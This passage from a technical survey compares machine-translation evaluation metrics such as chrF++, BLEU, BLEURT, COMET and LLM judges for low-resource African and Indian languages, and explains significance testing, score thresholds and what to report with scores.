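| COMET-22 | 0.405 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.198 | 0.342 |
| AfriCOMET 1.1 | 0.476 | 0.596 | 0.518 | 0.237 | 0.538 |
| SSA-COMET | 0.502 | 0.700 | 0.732 | 0.327 | 0.626 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.471 | 0.710 | 0.750 | 0.487 | 0.625 |

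AfriCOMET 1.1 and SSA-COMET have the same design and the same base model, which was trained on text in 76 languages. The difference of 0.088 between their averages is therefore a fair estimate of how much the local ratings added. The ratings made the biggest difference in Wolof, where AfriCOMET scored below chrF++ and SSA-COMET scored 0.160 above it. On average, SSA-COMET scored 0.140 higher than chrF++ and 0.252 higher than BLEU.

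chrF++ beat SSA-COMET only in Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. SSA-COMET's base model was not trained on Emakhuwa text, and the metric's own training data included no ratings of Emakhuwa translations. Gemini did better than both metrics when its prompt included five rated examples. Asking it to mark errors before giving a score lowered its average agreement with human ratings from 0.625 to 0.590, and the other seven language models in the comparison also did worse with that method.

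chrF++ beat COMET-22 in eight of the ten languages, but the test favoured chrF++. To remove doubtful ratings, Li and colleagues deleted translations whose human score was in the top fifth and whose chrF was in the bottom fifth, and the reverse. Those are precisely the cases in which chrF disagrees most with people. For the five languages that appear in both African studies, chrF++ led COMET-22 by 0.169 here and by 0.063 in the earlier study, which had no such filter. The larger number of systems may also have widened the gap. In both studies, though, the lead is there.

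Collecting such ratings was relatively inexpensive. Each rater received about $590 for 3,300 ratings, and the reference translations cost $700 per language, for a total of roughly $1,900 per language in direct payments.

In the Indian languages, learned metrics already agreed with human ratings better than chrF++ did, and retraining added only a little. Sai and colleagues retrained a COMET model on two thirds of their ratings at a time and tested it on the remaining third. The average Kendall correlation rose from 0.367 to 0.393. When they trained only on the four languages not being tested, it rose to 0.379, so a little under half of the gain carried over to a language without ratings.

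### Text generated from tables

*TaTA* (Gehrmann, Ruder and colleagues, 2022) tested metrics on a different task, in which a model describes a table of health or population statistics in one sentence. The data set covers Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba, along with Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Russian. Fluent speakers judged whether each sentence was understandable and whether the table supported everything in it, so a sentence with a single wrong number failed.

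The Pearson correlation with these human judgements was 0.12 for BLEURT-20 and 0.16 for chrF. The study didn't test BLEU. It used both metrics to score each sentence against at least three references and kept the highest score. For understandability alone, BLEURT-20 had a correlation of 0.22, and no other existing metric exceeded 0.13.

Gehrmann and colleagues then trained their own metric, StATA, on human judgements for this task. A version that used only the candidate and the references, as BLEURT does, reached 0.53, while one that used the table instead of the references reached 0.66. With a much smaller base model, the metric reached only 0.21.

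This result reflects the task more than the languages. The correlations cover all the languages together, including English and French. A correct sentence can contain different facts from the table than the references do, and a wrong one can differ from a reference by a single digit, so BLEURT and chrF would probably track human judgement poorly in English as well.

A metric trained for one data set is also hard for others to reuse. *The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation with Question-Answer Blueprints* (2025) uses a separately trained copy of StATA, whose scores aren't comparable with the original ones.

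### WMT's fallback to chrF++

For most languages, the organisers of WMT's 2025 translation task ranked systems provisionally by combining LLM judges with learned metrics. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, they used only chrF++. According to the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, nobody had established that the usual metrics were reliable in these two languages, but good human references were available. The organisers acknowledged that chrF++ had repeatedly correlated poorly with human judgement. They chose it because its faults were better known, though they had no evidence that it worked in either language.

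Some systems ranked very differently when the metric changed. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the provisional rankings for Czech and Egyptian Arabic, which used learned metrics and LLM judges, but 21st of 35 in Bhojpuri, which used a different metric. The system may be weak in Bhojpuri, or the learned metrics may have overrated it elsewhere.

In WMT's 2025 results, chrF and BLEU both ranked the Bhojpuri systems more accurately than COMET-22 and GPT-4.1 did. But chrF++ scores had been used to help choose which systems people would rate, so a good system that scored too low on chrF++ could have been left out of the comparison.

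### Is chrF the safer choice?

Researchers often recommend chrF or chrF++ for languages with little data, and there is a good case for preferring them to BLEU. chrF++ had higher average agreement with human judgement than BLEU in both African studies and the Indian one, by 0.04 to 0.11, with exceptions such as Twi.

The advice against learned metrics holds mainly for languages that the base model wasn't trained on. For COMET-22, these include Igbo, Yoruba, Kikuyu, Luo and Twi, and even SSA-COMET's base model wasn't trained on Emakhuwa. It is poor advice for Tamil or Somali, where a learned metric did clearly better without being trained on human ratings in the language. De Gibert and de Gibert chose chrF++ as their main metric for Esperanto because of WMT's 2025 results, but then found that their own human ratings agreed better with COMET and MetricX.

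The label "low-resource" is therefore too broad to guide the choice of metric, since a language it covers can have a large Wikipedia but no human ratings, or can lack both. The base model's list of training languages is a better guide, though Xhosa and Luo show that it is imperfect.

There is little direct evidence on BLEURT, and neither of the African translation studies included it. Its results in the Indian languages suggest that it agrees with human judgement better than chrF++ does when its base model was trained on the language. In other languages it would probably fail much as COMET-22 did, and it would have even less information because it doesn't use the source text.

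chrF may track human judgement poorly even where it is the best available metric. Its correlation with the AfriMTE ratings was 0.002 for Yoruba translations of TED talks. Adjovi and colleagues suggest keeping machine-translated Hausa for training data if its chrF++ is above 35, but their evidence consists of averages for a few systems, which don't show that an individual sentence scoring above 35 is a good translation.

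### Poor references

Reference translations can be badly wrong. Adjovi and colleagues took their Fongbe references from a collection of sentence pairs that software had matched on the web, and about 6% of a sample of 50 had severe faults. One reference was romanised Chinese, and another was a string of corrupted characters where the source sentence was "Looking forward to 3 days off!" Even a perfect translation would score close to zero against either.

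Garbled references do limited harm to a ranking because they lower every system's score, but references from one kind of text can favour particular systems. About a third of the Fongbe sample was religious, and in *Nsanku* all the references for 43 Ghanaian languages are Bible verses. A model that saw those verses in training may reproduce them, which raises its BLEU and chrF scores even if it cannot translate a news report. *Nsanku* has no human ratings that could be used to detect this.

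Metrics that can score a translation without a reference are useful when good references are unavailable. When Li and colleagues withheld the references, SSA-COMET's average agreement with human judgement fell only from 0.626 to 0.579, and Gemini's from 0.625 to 0.603. Their references were careful professional translations, so if the references were bad, scoring from the source alone could easily work better than using them. BLEURT, chrF and BLEU all require a reference.

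### Unsettled spelling and scarce raters

If schools don't teach a standard spelling, two competent writers may spell the same word differently. English has a mild version of this problem with "color" and "colour", which BLEU treats as a mismatch and chrF scores at 47 out of 100 when they are compared as single words. When such variants occur in every sentence, a good translation can lose many points. Leaving out tone marks has a similar effect in languages such as Fongbe that normally write them. A learned metric may handle variants better if its base model was trained on both spellings, but this is least likely for the languages where spelling varies most.

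Raters have trouble with the written language too. Adjovi and colleagues recruited Fongbe speakers who rated their own speaking at 4.6 out of 5, but their reading at 3.0 and their writing at 2.0. They may judge a text accurately once they have worked out what it says, yet miss a wrong tone mark or penalise an unfamiliar spelling.

Choosing raters carefully doesn't guarantee agreement. Li and colleagues accepted only pairs of raters who had agreed on more than 80% of a trial set, but the two Zulu raters' scores on 300 shared translations had a Pearson correlation of 0.249. They excluded Zulu, Igbo and Lingala from the test for this reason.

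Noisy ratings also limit how closely any metric can be measured to agree with human judgement. If two raters' scores correlate at r and their errors are independent, even a perfect metric will correlate at only about √r with one rater's scores. The raters' correlation was 0.406 in Hausa and 0.757 in Twi, which gives limits of about 0.64 and 0.87. This probably explains much of the difference between SSA-COMET's results in Hausa (0.502) and Twi (0.700).

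## Choosing metrics, reading score differences and reporting them

Once a program has checked the output for empty texts, repeats and the wrong language or script, the choice of metric depends mainly on the language and the quality of the references.

### Choosing by case

| Situation | Metrics to run | When human ratings are unavoidable |
|---|---|---|
| The metric has learned from text and ratings in the language, and the references are good (German, Chinese) | A learned metric or a strong LLM judge, plus chrF | The metrics disagree, or the lead is small and the decision matters |
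| The metric's base model has seen the language, but the metric has seen no ratings in it (Tamil and Polish for BLEURT-20) | The learned metric, plus chrF++ | The first time anyone uses the metric in that language, or when it disagrees with chrF++ |
| The base model hasn't seen the language (Twi and Luo for COMET-22) | chrF++, plus a regional metric or an LLM judge that covers the language | Before anyone relies on the translations |
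| No trustworthy reference | An LLM judge, or another metric that needs only the source and the candidate | No such metric knows the language |
| The developers tuned the system on a metric | Metrics of a different kind from that one | Before anyone claims an improvement |

For well-resourced languages, no metric has consistently performed best. BLEURT-20 clearly outperformed chrF from 2022 to 2024, chrF outperformed COMET-22 in 2025, and the best LLM judges outperformed both in 2026. Using two metrics of different kinds is therefore safer than using one. LLM judges have the best recent record, but a company can change or withdraw its model, and then nobody can reproduce the scores. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) left LLM judges out of their comparison in *Navigating the Metrics Maze* for this reason. Adding chrF takes almost no extra work. BLEU is useful mainly for comparison with older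 papers.

A lack of human ratings in a language for training is a weak reason to reject a learned metric if its base model was pretrained on text in that language, as BLEURT-20's results for Indian languages showed. But few languages have been tested this way, so it makes sense to check the metric against a small set of human ratings before relying on it.

If a learned metric's base model wasn't trained on the language, its scores can be misleading, as COMET's reversed ranking for Fongbe showed. A metric trained on languages from the region, such as SSA-COMET, is the better choice where one exists. Otherwise the usual fallback is chrF++, or plain chrF for a language written without spaces between words.

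Bansal and colleagues faced this problem with health texts in 36 languages, many of which the learned metrics didn't cover well. They called a system usable for a language if it scored at least 30 on BLEU and 45 on chrF++, and borderline if it met only one of those cutoffs. The BLEU cutoff comes from a rule of thumb in Google's documentation, and the chrF++ cutoff from a project on toxic text. A small human evaluation found the combination reasonably accurate, but it covered only translations into English. Nobody has checked the cutoffs for translations out of English, which a health warning written in English would need.

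To find out whether the references are trustworthy, a user can mix them with the system outputs and have bilingual raters score them all, as WMT does. If the references rank in the middle, BLEU, chrF and BLEURT will penalize some translations for being better than the reference. It may then be best to buy new references.

Lavie and colleagues warn developers against evaluating a system with any metric used in its training. Someone who tuned a system on COMET would learn more from chrF than from a closely related metric such as COMETKiwi, and would learn most from human raters.

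### Is the lead more than sampling noise?

Suppose system A scores higher than system B on a test set. B might have scored higher on different sentences of the same kind. *Bootstrap resampling* estimates how likely that is without collecting new sentences.

The program builds a new test set of the same size by drawing segments at random from the original. It puts each segment back after drawing it, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then scores both systems on the new set and records the difference. It repeats this, say, 1,000 times. If A leads on at least 95% of the new sets, people usually call the lead statistically significant. The range of the middle 95% of the differences is a confidence interval for the lead.

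Suppose a test set has five segments and A's scores minus B's are 4, 3, −1, 2 and −3, so A leads by 1 point on average. One draw might contain the first segment twice and leave out the second, which gives 4, 4, −1, 2 and −3 and a lead of 1.2. Another might give 3, −1, −1, −3 and −3, which puts B ahead by 1. A fails to lead in 702 of the 3,125 possible draws, or 22%, so its lead could easily be due to chance.

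Both systems must be scored on the same segments in every draw. Otherwise one might get more of the hard sentences, which would add noise to the comparison. For standard BLEU, the program must also add up the n-gram counts again for each draw.

Even a small lead can be statistically significant if the test set is large enough. The margin of error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of segments. If a lead of 0.4 points has a margin of error of 0.6 on 1,000 segments, the margin on 4,000 will be about 0.3, and the same lead will be significant. When Kocmi and colleagues enlarged the test set for three pairs of WMT systems, the score differences hardly changed but the p-values kept falling.

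The bootstrap also can't detect a bias in the metric, such as BLEU's tendency to underrate paraphrases.

### Would people notice the difference?

Many researchers treat a lead of 2 BLEU points as a real improvement. Lo, Knowles and Goutte (2023), in *Beyond Correlation*, suggest that this rule may come from a 2004 paper by Philipp Koehn. He found that 300 sentences were enough to identify the system with the higher BLEU on a much larger test set if the true difference was at least 2 to 3 points. This result involved no human ratings.

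Lo and colleagues compared score differences with human ratings from WMT's 2019 to 2022 tests. When two systems differed by 2 BLEU points, there was only a 56% chance that raters had found a significant difference between them. The chance was 70% for a difference of 5 points and 91% for 10.

WMT repeated this kind of analysis in 2025 for the 14 language pairs with references. Lavie and colleagues tested each pair of systems for a significant difference in the human ratings. They then fitted a non-decreasing curve relating the difference in metric score to the probability of a significant human preference, and found the score difference at which that probability reached 80%. A second curve gave the score difference that was itself statistically significant in 80% of cases.

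Kocmi and colleagues asked an easier question, which is how often raters put two systems in the same order as the metric, whether or not the raters' preference was significant. They used 6,530 pairs of systems from an extended version of Microsoft's archive. For each size of lead, they took the 300 pairs with the closest leads and calculated the share on which the metric and the raters agreed. They then fitted a smooth curve to the results:

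agreement = a / (1 + e^(−b × lead))

Here b determines how fast agreement rises with the lead, and a is the ceiling it approaches. BLEU's ceiling is below 90%, so on this curve no lead in BLEU gives 90% agreement. chrF reaches 90% at a lead of 3.05 points, and BLEURT-20 reaches it at 1.73 points when its scores are multiplied by 100.

These are the leads needed for 80% in each analysis:

| What happens in 80% of cases | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT-20 (× 100) |
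|---|---|---|---|
| The metric's difference is statistically significant (WMT 2025) | 0.87 | 0.66 | – |
| Raters significantly prefer the higher-scoring system (WMT 2025) | 3.0 | 2.8 | – |
| Raters find a significant difference (WMT 2019–2022) | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Raters put the systems in the same order as the metric (Microsoft) | 2.34 | 1.63 | 1.07 |

The two middle rows also depend on how many ratings WMT collected. With more ratings, smaller preferences among raters become significant, so the required lead falls.

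### A lead of 1.5 BLEU and 0.9 chrF

Suppose A beats B by 1.5 points on BLEU and 0.9 on chrF. Both leads exceed the first pair of WMT thresholds (0.87 and 0.66), so they are probably more than sampling noise. A bootstrap on the actual outputs would be a better test of this than a general threshold, and it takes minutes.

Both leads fall well short of the second pair (3.0 and 2.8), so it is uncertain whether raters would significantly prefer A. In Microsoft's data, leads of this size matched raters' judgements about 71% of the time for BLEU and 68% for chrF. Combining the two figures doesn't make a stronger case, because the metrics tend to make the same mistakes.

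The reliability of a BLEU lead also depends on how A and B are related. Kocmi and colleagues found that a lead of 2 BLEU points agreed with raters about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other. Between unrelated systems, agreement was about 55%, barely above chance. A lead of 1.5 is therefore decent evidence of an improvement if A is B with more training data, but very weak evidence if A and B come from different companies.

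In the WMT results of 2025 and 2026, chrF ranked mostly unrelated systems fairly well. Kocmi and colleagues' conclusion that nobody should ever use BLEU or chrF to compare unrelated systems therefore seems too strict. Those tests included systems far apart in quality, though, so they support relying on large chrF leads but not small ones.

Whether to pay for human ratings then depends on how serious a mistake would be. A developer choosing between two versions of the same system can reasonably pick A without them, but a hospital choosing a translation service needs them, as do researchers who claim in a paper that A is better.

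### Why a general threshold may not fit one language

WMT's 2025 thresholds combine 14 language pairs. A BLEU point doesn't mean the same thing in all of them, partly because the Chinese scores count characters while most of the others count words. Lo and colleagues calculated separate thresholds for groups of target languages, again for an 80% chance of a significant human difference:

| Target language | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT-20 (× 100) |
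|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.0 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Twelve others, including German, Russian and Bengali | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Chinese and Japanese | 8.0 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

A BLEURT-20 lead of 2.5 points would pass the threshold for Chinese and Japanese but would be less than half the threshold for English. Thresholds vary even more between individual language pairs. In WMT's 2024 test, the BLEU threshold was 1.4 for Japanese–Chinese, 5.4 for English–German and 11 for English–Spanish. Each of these values is based on few systems, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they show that an average of 3.0 can be far from the threshold for a particular pair.

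The threshold also depends on the kind of text and the rating protocol. In the 2022 data, the BLEU threshold was 10 for news, 22 for conversations and 23 for e-commerce texts. With MQM ratings instead of scores from 0 to 100, BLEU's threshold rose from 5.5 to 12.9, while BLEURT-20's fell from 5.2 to 2.8.

An organisation that regularly has people rate its translations can do better by checking how often raters in its own past comparisons preferred the higher-scoring system at different score differences. Lavie et al. and Lo et al. both stress that their thresholds are meant to build intuition, not to replace significance tests or human evaluation.

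### Comparing scores between languages

A system that scores 35 BLEU for German and 22 for Finnish isn't necessarily better at German. Word forms, scripts and reference translations vary between languages, and all affect the score. Learned metrics have the same problem because their training data also varies by language.

The size of this effect is hard to measure because a difference in scores could also reflect a real difference in quality. In *XQ-MEval* (2026), Liu, Qu and colleagues tried to hold quality constant. They started from 102 English sentences with professional translations into Chinese, Japanese, Lao, Vietnamese, Indonesian, French, Spanish, Sinhala and German. GPT-4o inserted single major errors into these translations: an added phrase, a missing phrase, a mistranslation or a passage left in English. Native speakers rejected any error that didn't work as intended. The researchers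 then used the remaining errors to make translations with one to five major errors each.

Under MQM, a translation with three major errors gets the same penalty in every language, so an ideal metric would also give it the same score. The researchers measured the actual spread as the standard deviation of the nine languages' average scores, divided by their mean:

| Major errors per translation | spBLEU | chrF | BLEURT-20 |
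|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 7.6% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 12.0% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 16.2% | 13.8% |

chrF varies most between languages at every level, with consistently lower scores for Chinese and Japanese. BLEURT-20 is almost uniform for good translations but not for bad ones. Its average for Chinese and Japanese is about 82 with one error, but with five errors it is 51.9 for Chinese and 48.2 for Japanese.

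Part of the increase down the table occurs because the same standard deviation is a larger percentage of a lower mean. Some of the spread may also reflect real differences in how serious the errors were. GPT-4o chose the errors separately for each language, so a missing phrase in German may have carried more meaning than one in Lao. However, the test probably understates the problem for spBLEU, because every translation in it is an edited copy of its reference. Real translations also differ from their references in wording that doesn't change the meaning, and the effect of those differences on the score varies between languages.

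These differences matter when researchers average scores over languages to get one figure for a multilingual system. A language in which the metric's scores spread widely then has more influence on the average. As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose converting each score before averaging:

z = (score − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the metric's scores in that language, calculated from a balanced mix of translations with zero to five errors. Suppose μ is 70 and σ is 15 in one language, and μ is 60 and σ is 20 in another. System P scores 80 in the first language and 60 in the second, while system Q scores 69 and 73. Q's plain average is higher, at 71 to P's 70. After conversion, P's average is higher, at 0.33 to Q's 0.29, because a point counts for less in the second language.

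The method brought modest gains. For artificial systems covering all nine languages, the Kendall correlation with the intended quality rose from 0.87 to 0.91 for BLEURT-20 and from 0.89 to 0.93 for COMET-22. The main comparison covers only neural metrics, so it doesn't show whether chrF or spBLEU would benefit. On real translations into German and Spanish, the method raised a COMETKiwi model's correlation with the MQM ranking from 0.451 to 0.468.

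The values of μ and σ exist only for these nine languages, and adding another requires building a set of errors for it. For most users it is simpler to report each language separately and count the languages in which each system leads. This avoids mixing the scales, though it ignores the size of the leads.

### Combining a metric with a small human sample

When human ratings are necessary, a metric can still reduce the number needed. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapted a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to the comparison of translation systems. People rate both systems' translations of a small random sample of segments, and the metric scores all the segments. The estimate of A's lead in human ratings is:

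estimated lead = H + λ × (M_unrated − M_rated)

H is A's average lead in the human ratings. M_rated and M_unrated are A's average leads in metric scores on the segments with and without human ratings, and λ determines how much the metric counts.

Suppose people rate 100 of 1,000 segments, and system A leads by 3 points in their ratings. A's lead on the metric is 5 points for those 100 segments and 4 points for the other 900, so the sample seems to have favoured A slightly. With λ = 0.6, the estimate of A's lead falls to 3 + 0.6 × (4 − 5) = 2.4 points.

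If the metric overrates A by the same amount everywhere, that amount appears in both M_unrated and M_rated and cancels out. If the metric's bias varies, it is still the same in both on average, because the sample is random. Even a heavily biased metric therefore doesn't bias the estimate.

The best λ depends on how closely the metric follows the raters from segment to segment. For each segment, let h be A's lead in the human ratings and m its lead in the metric scores. If there are L rated and U unrated segments, then:

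λ = covariance(h, m) / ((1 + L/U) × variance(m))

If h and m are unrelated, λ is about 0 and only the human ratings count. When unrated segments far outnumber rated ones, the share of ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between h and m. A correlation of 0.5 saves about 25% of the ratings, and one of 0.63 about 40%.

Older metrics may save very little when the systems are good. The Pairwise Difference Pearson figures for English–German in 2024 are a similar kind of correlation, and squaring them suggests savings of 8% for BLEURT-20, 4% for chrF and 2% for BLEU. These estimates are rough because the statistic combines all pairs of systems, while the saving depends on the two being compared.

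Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of WMT data from 2022 to 2024, with 20 to 200 rated segments and 800 unrated ones. Adding BLEU or MetricX scores to the human ratings narrowed the confidence intervals, and MetricX helped much more. GEMBA, an LLM judge, gave very narrow intervals when used alone, but they contained the true human difference only about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. When GEMBA was combined with human ratings, that figure rose to close to 95%.

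Raters should score both systems on the same segments, because using different segments for each system more than doubled the variance for English–German. With few rated segments, the standard significance test can also give significant results too often, so Gao and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead. The method assumes that a system's score is the average of its segment scores, so users of BLEU or chrF have to average sentence scores. It can't correct raters' mistakes.

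### What to report

SacreBLEU prints a *signature* with each score, which records most of the settings. This is the one that Lavie and colleagues give for BLEU at WMT in 2025:

`nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|v:2.3.1`

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| nrefs:1 | Each segment has one reference |
| case:mixed | Capital letters count, so "Friday" doesn't match "friday" |
| eff:no | All four n-gram lengths count, even if the text is too short to contain some of them |
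| tok:13a | The default tokenizer |
| smooth:exp | Smoothing by the halving method |
| v:2.3.1 | The version of SacreBLEU |

The tokenizer field was zh for Chinese output, ja-mecab for Japanese and ko-mecab for Korean, so seeing 13a beside a Japanese BLEU score is a reason to disregard the score.

A chrF signature gives the longest character n-gram (nc:6), the longest word n-gram (nw:0 for chrF, nw:2 for chrF++) and whether spaces count. It has no tokenizer field. The 2 in chrF2, the name at the front, is the value of β.

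The signature doesn't show where a user's own references came from, so a report should state whether translators wrote them from scratch or corrected machine output, and whether anyone checked the quality of the references. It should also name the test set, describe any Unicode or script conversion, and state whether the score was computed from summed counts or by averaging segment scores.

A report of BLEURT scores should give the checkpoint, such as BLEURT-20, and the software version. It should also state the scale, since some papers multiply the scores by 100, and explain how texts over the length limit were handled. For an LLM judge, the equivalent details are the exact model, the date and the full prompt.

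Old and new scores can be safely compared only if the same software produced both. Bansal and colleagues rescored their saved translations from 2023 and 2025 with the SacreBLEU version they used in 2026. Google's chrF++ score for Somali–English fell from 57.5 in 2023 to 37.1 in 2025, then rose to 59.4 in 2026. Because the same version scored all three sets, the translations must have changed.

Every claimed lead also needs a measure of uncertainty. For the example above, an adequate report could read: "A scores 1.5 BLEU higher than B on 1,000 news segments (95% interval 0.6 to 2.4, paired bootstrap, 1,000 samples). Translators wrote the single reference from scratch. We collected no human ratings." The SacreBLEU signature would follow.
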